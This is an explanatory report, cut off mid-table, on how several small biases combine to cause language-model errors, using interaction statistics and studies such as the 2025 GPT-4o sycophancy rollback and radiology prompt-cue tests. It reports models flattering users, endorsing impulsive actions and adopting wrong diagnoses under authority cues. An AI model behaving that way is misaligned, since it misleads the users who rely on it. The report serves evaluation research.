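# Testing for AI errors caused by several small biases acting together

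## What a compound failure is and why single-bias tests miss it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make some errors systematically. For instance, if a user mentions that an expert favours answer C, a model often becomes more likely to pick C, even when C is wrong. A *bias* is a tendency like this to shift an answer in response to something that should matter less or not at all. A *failure mode* is a particular way of going wrong, such as adopting a mistaken diagnosis that the user has suggested.

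A *compound failure* is an error that happens only when two or more weaknesses, each possibly mild, are present together, or that becomes much more likely when they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the facts in a question favour the right answer by 3 points. An expert's mistaken opinion adds 2 points to one of the wrong answers, and a misleading detail adds 2 points to the same wrong answer. The right answer stays ahead by a point with either cue alone, but falls behind by a point when both are present. Someone who tests the cues one at a time will record two passes and miss the failure, however many times they repeat those tests.

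### Factors, effects and interactions

The terms for describing such cases come from experimental statistics. A *factor* is a condition that the tester varies, and its *levels* are the values it can take. Horne, Reyner and Barrett, in *Driving impairment due to sleepiness is exacerbated by low alcohol intake*, tested two factors, each with two levels: normal or restricted sleep, and alcohol or a placebo. Twelve healthy young men drove for two hours on a simulated motorway under these conditions while the researchers measured how far they drifted out of lane. The alcohol put them at about half the UK legal limit, too little for a roadside breathalyser to detect. The researchers wanted to know how this small dose affects a driver who is already sleepy, which they could not have learned by testing only rested drivers who had drunk alcohol and tired drivers who were sober.

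*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) illustrates the arithmetic with lung cancer risks for people with neither of two exposures, only the first, only the second, and both.

| Lung cancer cases per 1,000 people | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 1.1 (neither) | 6.7 (asbestos only) |
| Smoker | 9.5 (smoking only) | 45.0 (both) |

The *single effect* of a factor is the change in risk when that factor alone is switched on and all others stay off. For smoking it is 9.5 − 1.1 = 8.4 cases per 1,000, and for asbestos 6.7 − 1.1 = 5.6. If the two effects merely added up, people with both exposures would have a risk of 1.1 + 8.4 + 5.6 = 15.1. Their actual risk is 45.0. The *interaction* is the difference, 29.9 cases per 1,000. In symbols it is

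$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00},$$

where $p$ is the risk and the two subscripts record whether each factor is on (1) or off (0). A positive result makes the joint effect *superadditive*, and a negative one makes it *subadditive*. This verdict holds for plain differences in risk, and the same four numbers can give a different one on another scale.

A factor's *main effect* is the change it brings averaged over the settings of the other factors. Smoking adds 8.4 cases per 1,000 among people without asbestos exposure and 38.3 among people with it, so in this table its main effect is about 23. That figure is far from the truth for both groups, which is a reason not to read main effects on their own where an interaction is large. (The lung cancer data also come from observing people, so these subtractions measure effects only if the groups were otherwise alike. Testers of language models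 have it easier, because they can set every factor themselves.)

A forecaster who saw only three of the four cells would have expected a third of the real risk in the last one. Engineers know this problem from manufacturing. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter on experimental design from the US standards institute, warns that many processes run at poor settings for years even though engineers have optimised each factor individually.

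### Testing one bias at a time

Most tests of language models still measure only one bias at a time. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), one of the largest studies, used over 2.8 million responses to measure how susceptible 45 models were to each of eight cognitive biases separately. Average susceptibility ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. One of the few exceptions is *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), whose test items each contain several biases.

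A 2026 radiology study is a careful example of the usual practice of testing one bias at a time. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten language models 400 board-style exam questions, half text only and half with an image. Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers posed every question with a plain prompt and with three altered prompts, each of which added one element: a confident, expert-like statement (authority), a hint that the more sophisticated answer was preferable (complexity), or a salient but misleading fact (anchoring).

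| Cues in the prompt | Mean accuracy, text questions | Mean accuracy, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Any two of the cues | not tested | not tested |
| All three cues | not tested | not tested |

On the image questions, every cue pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the cues steered models towards particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Two countermeasures recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Instructing the model to find and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing it an example of a prompt that had led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions.

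Three cues, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and the experiment covers four of them. The other four matter in practice because a hurried radiologist can easily write a prompt that contains both a senior colleague's opinion and a misleading detail from the patient's history. If the losses on text questions added up, accuracy would be 59.3% with the authority and anchoring cues together and 49.2% with all three cues. If the cues mislead models on the same questions, three cues might do no more harm than the authority cue alone, and accuracy would stay near 63.7%. Accuracy could also fall well below 49% if many of the answers that stayed correct under each cue alone were close to changing. On the image questions, the losses cannot simply add, because any two of them total more than the 59.5 points available to lose. The published averages for the text questions are compatible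 with all of these outcomes, and testing more questions with the same four combinations would only make the four known numbers more precise.

Later work in a neighbouring field used a similar design. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five newer models 200 diagnostic scenarios under three prompts. One was neutral, one suggested a particular wrong diagnosis, and one stated that a specialist had judged the finding consistent with that wrong diagnosis. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% under the neutral prompt and dropped to between 28.5% and 44.0% under the specialist prompt. The three prompts are levels of a single factor. Comparing them shows what invoking a specialist adds to a wrong suggestion, but it cannot show whether the suggestion and the appeal to authority interact, because no prompt invoked a specialist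 without also giving the wrong diagnosis.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The compound failure in the radiology studies is only a possibility, but OpenAI may have released a model with one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes how this happened.

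In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For a typical update, OpenAI's engineers prepare many small adjustments, which are "independently tested and then combined into a single updated model". The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

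Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought this had probably amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it knows about a user, had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

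OpenAI reviewed the combined model before launch. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one by giving it to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several of them were thinking of tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in their hands-on testing, and no pre-launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI trusted the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

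So the testing had two gaps. Tests of the individual changes could not have revealed a joint effect, and the tests of the combined model did not measure the behaviour that went wrong. Closing only one gap might not have helped. For example, a team that tried every combination of the changes, but scored the results on mathematics, coding and user approval, would probably have launched the same model.

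The evidence for joint causation is weaker than the story's fame suggests. OpenAI said only that, in its "early assessment", each change "may have played a part", and it published no experiment that separates the changes. For the three named changes, such an experiment would mean training eight models, one for each subset, and scoring all of them for sycophancy. Other accounts are simpler. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, attributes the problem to one cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts may not conflict with OpenAI's later one. Adding weight to user approval reduces the relative weight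 of everything else, so the new feedback signal could have weakened the primary one even without the changes to memory and data freshness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the March version the company restored was itself sycophantic, so some of the problem predated the combination.

Later research has examined the suspected causes, but again mostly one at a time. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the responses that people had preferred in three public datasets. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. This is some evidence against the idea that human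 approval alone teaches flattery, although none of the data came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

Memory, however, now looks like a more likely contributor to excessive agreement than OpenAI thought. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of interactions from 38 users and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 points on average.

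The same experiments also tested the profile and a long conversation matching the user's persona, separately and together. The conversation alone raised inappropriate agreement by about 1.7 points. Adding the two separate effects would predict a rise of nearly 9 points, but the profile followed by the conversation raised it by 3.53, less than the profile did alone. Distance explains part of this, since the conversation put 32,000 tokens (word fragments) between the profile and the question, and an equally long technical conversation also weakened the profile's effect.

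### Patterns that resemble compound failures

People can easily mistake the effects of a single bias for a compound failure, because one bias can produce many different errors. The April version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and all of this may have come from a single tendency to please. In a log, such errors look like separate weaknesses. But if they share one cause, fixing that cause should reduce them all, and there is no combination to look for.

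An early error can also set off later ones. This is common in agents, systems in which a model works through a long task in many steps, sometimes passing results to other models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to their origins and finds a median of five recorded hops between the original fault and the visible symptom. Typically one agent forms a false belief and sends it to another, and an agent then acts on it. Correcting the first error prevents the later ones, which exist only because of it. In a compound failure, the weaknesses don't cause one another. Deleting the expert's mistaken opinion from the prompt leaves the misleading detail in place, and that detail still pulls the answer the wrong way.

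An error counts as a compound failure only if several weaknesses cause it, though a real incident can also involve a chain of errors. In 26 of the 95 agent runs, a second, causally independent fault also led to the failure. Those runs are only candidates for compound failures, because some might have failed with either fault alone.

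## Deciding whether effects add up or exceed their sum

The interaction formula from the lung cancer example applies equally to two biases, with $p$ as the model's error rate. Its result, the interaction contrast, is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects:

$$(p_{11}-p_{00}) - [(p_{10}-p_{00}) + (p_{01}-p_{00})] = p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}.$$

All four rates include the errors the model makes with neither bias present, so subtracting both $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ from $p_{11}$ removes those errors one time too many. The last term, $p_{00}$, corrects this. The result also equals $(p_{11}-p_{01}) - (p_{10}-p_{00})$, which is the effect of the first bias when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent.

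### The verdict depends on the scale

In an invented example, each of two biases triples the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer). A model with a base error rate of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. One bias raises the odds to 3 to 99, an error rate of 2.9%, and both raise them to 9 to 99, an error rate of 8.3%. The contrast is +3.5 percentage points, so the joint effect is superadditive. If the base error rate is 50% instead, it rises to 75% with one bias and 90% with both. The contrast is then −10 points, so the joint effect is subadditive.

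The biases are equally strong in both cases. On the log-odds scale, each one adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whatever the base rate, and the contrast is exactly zero. The cases lie at different positions on the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The curve gets steeper up to 50% and flatter afterwards, so equal steps in log-odds produce growing steps in probability below 50% and shrinking ones above it. For two harmful biases that add in log-odds, the joint effect is superadditive in probability when the base rate and the joint error rate total less than 100%, as they do in most tests of competent models, and subadditive when they total more.

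The conclusion from the lung cancer figures also depends on the scale. In cases per 1,000 people, smoking and asbestos are strongly superadditive. But *A Tutorial on Interaction* also compares them as ratios. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Together they multiply it by 40.9, less than the nearly 53 expected if the ratios multiplied. If two factors both have an effect, they must interact in risk differences, risk ratios, or both, so reporting only that two biases interact adds little to reporting that both have an effect.

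### Biases that add up inside the model

A simple model shows how harmless-looking biases can produce a high error rate together. Suppose that a correct answer has a safety margin of 3 standard deviations of random noise, and that each bias uses up 1 standard deviation of it. An error occurs when the biases and the noise together exceed the margin. With $k$ biases present, the error rate is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(k-3),$$

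where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below $x$. This is the points example from the start of the report with noise added, and its numbers are again an illustration.

| Biases present | Margin left | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.13% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 34.1 points |

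Each bias alone raises the error rate by 2.1 points, so adding the single effects predicts an error rate of about 6.6% for all three together. The actual rate is 50%, even though no bias strengthens another and each reduces the margin by the same amount. The first bias moves only the thin tail of the bell curve past the threshold, and each later one moves a thicker slice. The error rate counts only the answers that have crossed the threshold, so an observer sees almost no change while the margin is shrinking and then a sudden jump.

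Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether a gene changes the effect of an environment. Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of G × E*, simulated 1,000 samples in which the effects of a gene and an environmental factor added up. They found no interaction in the outcome itself but a clear one in its logarithm. They also proved a rule for the direction of such artefacts. Suppose effects add on a hidden scale, and the measured outcome rises with that scale along an upward-curving line. Two factors that push the outcome the same way will then show a positive interaction, and two that push it in opposite ways will show a negative one. The rule assumes equal noise in all conditions and covers only the half of the S-shaped curve below 50%.

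This matters for countermeasures, which reduce errors. In the threshold model, an instruction that adds 1 standard deviation of margin lowers the error rate by 0.13 percentage points when no bias is present and by 2.1 when one is. A developer could easily conclude that the instruction targets the bias, although it would help equally against anything that reduces the margin. By the same rule, if testers combine one bias with many others, all harmful and all at low error rates, and find both positive and negative interactions, a single upward-curving scale cannot have produced them all.

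Comparing a combined effect with the sum of the separate effects can be misleading. *Analysis of drug combinations*, a review of methods, gives the example of two hypothetical drugs with identical dose–effect curves. Four units of either drug produce 25% of the full effect, so adding the effects predicts 50% for 4 units of each. But 8 units of one drug alone produce 91%, so even a drug combined with itself would seem to show synergy. The equivalent control for a language model is to strengthen one cue, for instance by citing two experts instead of one. If that raises errors as much as an expert plus a misleading detail does, combining different cues has no special effect.

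With three biases, testers can also separate the pairwise interactions from the interaction that appears only when all three are present. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the excess-risk measures described below to do this. In the threshold model, the 50% rate exceeds the simple sum by 43.4 points. The three pairwise interactions account for 34.4 points and the three-way interaction for 9.1 (figures are rounded). So a large three-way interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the AI model has a special weakness to that combination.

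### Independent causes

Adding effects also double-counts answers that either bias alone would make wrong. In a hypothetical test with no background errors, suppose one bias makes 20% of answers wrong and another makes 30% wrong. If they act independently, 80% of answers remain correct after the first bias and 70% of those remain correct after the second, so 56% are correct and 44% are wrong, rather than the 50% that addition predicts.

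Pharmacologists call this benchmark Bliss independence. Bliss's original example, according to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, was an organism that dies from two poisons, which may attack different vital systems. With a base error rate, the formula for independent causes becomes

$$1-p_{11} = \frac{(1-p_{10})(1-p_{01})}{1-p_{00}}.$$

The division is needed because both single-bias conditions already include the background errors. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* defines synergy as fewer cells surviving both drugs than the product predicts.

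Applying all three benchmarks to the illustrations so far gives quite different predictions for the joint error rate.

| Illustration | Neither, one, both | Sum of effects | Independent causes | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds triple, low base | 1%, 2.9%, 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Odds triple, high base | 50%, 75%, 90% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Threshold model | 0.13%, 2.3%, 15.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 28.6% |

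In the middle row, the joint error rate is below the sum of the effects and above the rate for independent causes, while the effects add exactly in log-odds. In the bottom row, two biases add exactly inside the model, but their joint effect is more than three times the sum of their separate effects in probability and less than the sum in log-odds. Only a scale that matches the noise, here the number of standard deviations, gives the right prediction.

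The independence formula also assumes that questions vulnerable to one bias are no more or less likely than other questions to be vulnerable to the second. If the same difficult questions are vulnerable to both, the joint error rate will be lower than the formula predicts. In the example with 20% and 30%, the joint rate would be 30% with complete overlap and 50% with no overlap. A joint rate above 50% would mean that some answers fail only when both biases are present.

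### When harm comes in cases

This last point holds more generally, and it is a good reason to look at probabilities. Some answers that fail with both biases would also fail with just one, but these make up at most $p_{10}$ of all answers for the first bias and $p_{01}$ for the second. So at least $p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}$ of all answers must fail with both biases but with neither alone. In the threshold model this minimum is 11.3%, and the true share is 13.6% if each question's noise stays the same in every condition. These answers are compound failures in the full sense, even though the biases simply add up inside the model.

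A positive interaction contrast is weaker evidence because it adds $p_{00}$. According to *A Tutorial on Interaction*, it is proof of such cases only if neither factor ever prevents the outcome for anyone. That assumption is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but less safe for a misleading cue, which might pull a model away from some other wrong answer. Failing either test doesn't rule out answers that need both biases, since the totals may not reveal them.

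Epidemiologists often work with the *relative excess risk due to interaction* (RERI), which is the interaction contrast divided by the base rate:

$$\text{RERI} = \frac{p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}}{p_{00}}.$$

Testers can calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) from risk ratios, without knowing the risks themselves. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives an invented example in which the risk is 4% with neither factor, 8% with one, 12% with the other, and 20% with both. If the two effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 16%, so the interaction contrast is 4 points. That equals the base rate, so the RERI is 1. The 4 points are also a fifth of the 20% risk with both factors, and this fraction is called the attributable proportion.

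A RERI above 1 means that $p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}$ is positive, so some cases must need both factors, whether or not either factor can also protect against the outcome. A RERI above 2 means that some people get the outcome if and only if both factors are present. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives a real example of infection with rotavirus and the parasite *Giardia*. Compared with people who have neither, the risk of diarrhoeal disease is 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times as high with *Giardia* alone and 10.72 times as high with both. The RERI is 7.96, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.13, is above 2.

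The RERI is a poor way to rank language models, however. Two models might both have an interaction contrast of 2 percentage points, but if one has a base error rate of 2% and the other of 1%, their RERIs will be 1 and 2. The second model looks worse only because its base error rate is lower.

Anyone who has to limit the number of errors should use plain probabilities rather than ratios. If the earlier asbestos figures show true effects, removing the exposure prevents 35.5 cancers per 1,000 smokers but only 5.6 per 1,000 non-smokers. The risk ratio is higher for non-smokers (6.1, against 4.7 for smokers), so a removal team that went by ratios would start with non-smokers' homes, where removal prevents fewer cancers. Likewise, a hospital that can filter misleading details out of only some prompts should start with those where filtering prevents the most wrong diagnoses, whatever the ratios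 are. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) point out in *Interpretation of Interaction* that differences in probability translate directly into numbers of individuals at risk.

### The case for log-odds

The main argument for log-odds is that equal changes in percentage points are often not equal changes in behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured how 12 features of a situation affect language models' tendency to take actions that people would disapprove of. The researchers note that going from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than going from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 points. Going from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% or 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, so these steps are about equal in log-odds. The researchers considered this property desirable and used log-odds to compare 23 models, whose base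 rates can differ a lot. But in their main statistical model they assume that the effects of the 12 features add in log-odds, so their use of the scale is not evidence that the effects add that way.

Log-odds predictions also stay between 0% and 100%, while sums of percentage points can fall outside that range. There is some evidence from medicine that relative effects carry over better from one population to another. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a review of 125 meta-analyses, which found that risk differences varied significantly between trials in 47% of them and odds ratios in only 35%. The tutorial warns that part of this gap may reflect a difference in statistical power.

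The way an error arises sometimes makes ratios the better scale. Suppose an error reaches the user only if one model drafts a wrong answer and a second model fails to catch it. In this example, with numbers the tutorial uses for a two-stage disease, each step goes wrong 1% of the time without bias. One bias raises the first rate to 2%, another raises the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's step. The final error rate is 0.01% with neither bias, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The ratios multiply exactly, and because the errors are rare, the effects almost exactly add in log-odds, but they are superadditive in probability. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders in children, recommends the multiplicative scale for this reason when risks act at successive stages.

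But finding that effects multiply does not prove that there are two stages. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative pattern points to a particular mechanism.

So the scale should depend on the decision. Probabilities are right for estimating how many extra errors a combination will cause, or where a fix will prevent the most. Log-odds are a better starting point for comparing models with different base rates, or for predicting how the same biases will affect a new model. The independent-causes formula is useful for checking whether two biases spoil separate sets of answers. Researchers who are unsure can follow the recommendation for drug experiments in *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* and use log-odds by default,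 while reporting the result on at least one other scale. Publishing all four error rates is better still, since readers can then calculate any of these measures.

### Interactions that survive a change of scale

Some interactions keep their sign on every sensible scale, most clearly the *crossover*, in which a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. A transformation that preserves the order of the rates cannot turn a rise into a fall, so it cannot remove the interaction. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a large British study of hormone replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it, while among obese women the ratio was 0.67.

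Crossovers are relatively rare, and Berrington de González and Cox caution that people who count only crossovers as interactions will miss important ones. A less demanding check is whether the joint effect of two harmful biases is superadditive in log-odds. If it is, and the base rate and the joint error rate total less than 100%, the effect must also be superadditive in probability. The reverse is not true, as the threshold model shows, so log-odds are the stricter test for rare errors.

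An experiment on phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords, shows a real crossover. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested language models as email agents that decide by themselves whether to follow the links in a message or block it. One part of the study independently varied the system prompt, which sets the agent's standing role, and the user prompt, which accompanies each email. Each was either neutral or security-oriented. The table gives the recall of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, meaning the share of phishing emails that it blocked.

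| | Neutral user prompt | Security-oriented user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-oriented system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The contrast is 85.7 − 98.5 − 67.4 + 52.8 = −27.4 points. A ceiling on recall explains only part of this. Recall was already 98.5% with one security prompt, and adding the single effects predicts an impossible 113.1%, so even perfect recall would have given a contrast of −13.1. But the ceiling cannot explain why recall fell. This is a crossover, because the security-oriented user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 under the security-oriented one.

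Log-odds, which have no ceiling, lead to the same verdict. The four values are 0.11, 0.73, 4.18 and 1.79, in the order neither, user prompt only, system prompt only and both, and their contrast is −3.0. Adding the single effects in log-odds predicts a recall of 99.2%. The observed odds of catching a phishing email were only about a twentieth of what that prediction implies. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed the same pattern, with a contrast of −30.7 points, or −2.3 in log-odds. There the user prompt added 26.0 points of recall in one setting and cost 4.7 in the other. (All these signs would flip if one counted missed emails instead of blocked ones, so a report of an interaction should name the outcome as well as the scale.)

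These effects don't show in the averages. For Gemini 3 Flash, the user prompt's main effect is +0.9 points because its gain and loss nearly cancel out. Litvak compares this with the system prompt's main effect of +32.0 points and concludes that the agent's role matters more than the wording of the task. The system prompt had larger effects, but a ratio of 35 to 1 exaggerates the difference, since the user prompt moved recall by more than 12 points in each setting. Recall alone also can't show whether the agent's judgement got worse. With both security prompts, the agent may have become more lenient towards all emails and so blocked fewer legitimate ones too.

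### Predictions for the radiology cues

The benchmarks can also give forecasts for combinations that nobody has tried. For the text questions in the radiology study that RSNA reported on, accuracy without cues was 84.8%, which is log-odds of 1.72. The authority, complexity and anchoring cues lower the log-odds by 1.16, 0.64 and 0.31. Subtracting all three gives −0.38, an accuracy of 41%, while adding the losses in percentage points gives an accuracy of 49%. Every number in the following table is an untested prediction.

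| Cues present together | Adding percentage points | Independent causes | Threshold model | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and complexity | 54% | 56% | 50% | 48% |
| Authority and anchoring | 59% | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| Complexity and anchoring | 70% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| All three | 49% | 53% | 43% | 41% |

The forecasts for complexity and anchoring combined are so close that an experiment on that pair could hardly tell them apart. With all three cues, the forecasts span 12 or 13 points, so testing all three together would be the most informative. The calculation treats ten different models as one. This distorts every forecast except the simple sum, because the log-odds of an average accuracy are not the average of the models' log-odds. A proper test would make a separate forecast for each model.

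On the image questions, the losses are too large to add in percentage points. Adding them in log-odds gives a forecast accuracy of 0.3% with all three cues, which is possible only if the cues steer the models away from the right answer almost every time. On the text questions, a joint accuracy no lower than the accuracy with the authority cue alone would count against all four forecasts.

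## What patterns to expect from language models

Several experiments published in 2026 changed two or more features of a prompt at once, and give some idea of which forecasts to trust. When weak cues all favour the same answer, adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts their combined effect fairly accurately. Facts about a person, such as race and gender, often have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Clear superadditive failures, where the combined effect is larger than the sum, are rarer, but one experiment with AI agents found a large one. Few of these experiments combined two biases in the strict sense, so testers can use them to judge what is plausible but not as a substitute for testing.

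### Many weak cues

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) measured how irrelevant details in a prompt combine. Each prompt ended with a question with two possible answers: whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or whether the model is conscious. The question followed irrelevant text with 10 to 20 variable slots. This text was a list of animals, a block of technical metadata, or a short story about a walk, with variations in either the story's wording or its typos.

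The researchers paired each of the four kinds of text with each of the three questions. In every one of these 12 settings they gave 16 models 12,000 random prompts and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. They then fitted an additive formula,

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(s_1) + \beta_2(s_2) + \dots + \beta_L(s_L),$$

where $s_i$ is the text in slot $i$ and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its estimated effect, whatever the other slots contain. On fresh prompts, the formula explained about 75% of the variation in log-odds in the median case, and between 54% and 93% in nine cases out of ten. It did worse for typing errors and better for metadata.

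The formula's error comes partly from interactions it leaves out and partly from estimation error in its coefficients (the animal lists alone need about 2,000 of them). To measure the interactions exactly, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with only two possible animals in each of ten slots and tested all 1,024 possible lists. They repeated this with 16 different sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance in log-odds and pairwise interactions for another 9.5%. Larger combinations accounted for the remaining 3.2%, and the share fell roughly exponentially as the number of animals involved grew. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for 95.2%.

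Interactions can matter to someone who tests a single pair, even with only a 9.5% share. Ten main effects make up the 87.3% and 45 pairwise interactions make up the 9.5%, so a typical interaction contrast is about 30% as large as a typical main effect. A forecast that adds two cues in log-odds could therefore easily be wrong by a third of one cue's effect.

The researchers also tested prompts for which the formula predicted extreme answers. By changing only the wording of six sentences in the story, they raised the probability that Qwen3-8B would approve of causing the harm from 6% to 99.93%. On average, the gap in log-odds between the two most extreme prompts was about 10 times the standard deviation among random prompts. To find out whether a few strong cues were responsible, they calculated the effective number of contributing slots,

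$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the part of the predicted gap that comes from slot $i$. The result is 1 if a single slot does all the work, and equals the number of slots if they all contribute equally. In examples from the paper it was 9.3 out of 10 for animals, 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases and 16.9 out of 20 for typing errors. Metadata was the exception, at 4.0 out of 12 in one case. There the question was whether the model preferred 5 or 7, and much of the effect came from a field that could itself contain the number 5.

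Reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer, were also susceptible. The researchers could not read these models' log-odds directly, so they estimated the effects from sampled answers and then checked each extreme prompt with 100 new answers.

| Model | Varied text | Question | Random prompts | Probability of one answer at the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Conscious? | 2,500 | 0% and 100% |
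| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | 5 or 7? | 8,100 | 1% and 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors | Cause harm? | 12,000 | 31% and 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Cause harm? | 6,000 | 8% and 76% |

For the first three rows, the researchers deliberately picked settings in which the model did not already give the same answer almost every time. The flips are also weaker evidence about additivity than the other models' results, because a rough formula can be good enough to find an extreme prompt.

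The researchers chose the cues in all the extreme prompts because they push in the same direction, so these prompts show what is possible but not how often it happens by chance. Random cues mostly cancel out. If 20 cues each move the log-odds by one unit in a random direction, the total is typically about 4.5 units, compared with 20 if they all push the same way. If the log-odds of random prompts follow a bell curve and the extremes lie 5 standard deviations on either side of the average, a random prompt reaches a given extreme about once in 3.5 million tries.

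Misleading cues in real prompts may favor the same wrong answer more often than random cues would, because they can have a common origin. A doctor who has settled on a wrong diagnosis might state it confidently, select details from the history that fit it, and ask a leading question. Together, such cues can cause many errors even if each is weak. In an invented example, ten cues each add 0.5 to the log-odds of an error that otherwise occurs 1% of the time. One cue raises the error rate to 1.6% and all ten raise it to 60%, whereas adding up the ten separate increases in percentage points would predict 7.4%. As in the threshold model, no cue strengthens another.

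The additive pattern also held in two models when the sentence around an animal list was reworded. The rewording shifted the overall preference for 5 or 7 but left the animals' effects almost the same. The formula was less accurate for lists that repeated an animal, and none of the prompts used to fit it had repeated one. Testers should likewise be careful about using an additive forecast to predict the effect of a stronger version of the same cue.

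### Learner errors and stereotypes

An experiment can seem to combine several weaknesses without adding any exposure. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) inserted typical English learners' mistakes into three tests of social bias. The clearest results come from WinoBias, in which a model has to decide whether a pronoun refers to, for example, a carpenter or a housekeeper. The bias score is the model's accuracy on sentences that match a gender stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict one.

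The table shows how much the score rose, on average over five models, when the researchers altered about 30% of the words.

| Type of error | Increase in bias score |
|---|---|
| Determiners (such as "a" and "the") | 1.9 points |
| Prepositions | 8.2 points |
| Verbs | 4.4 points |
| Spelling | 4.3 points |
| Four types combined | 5.0 points |

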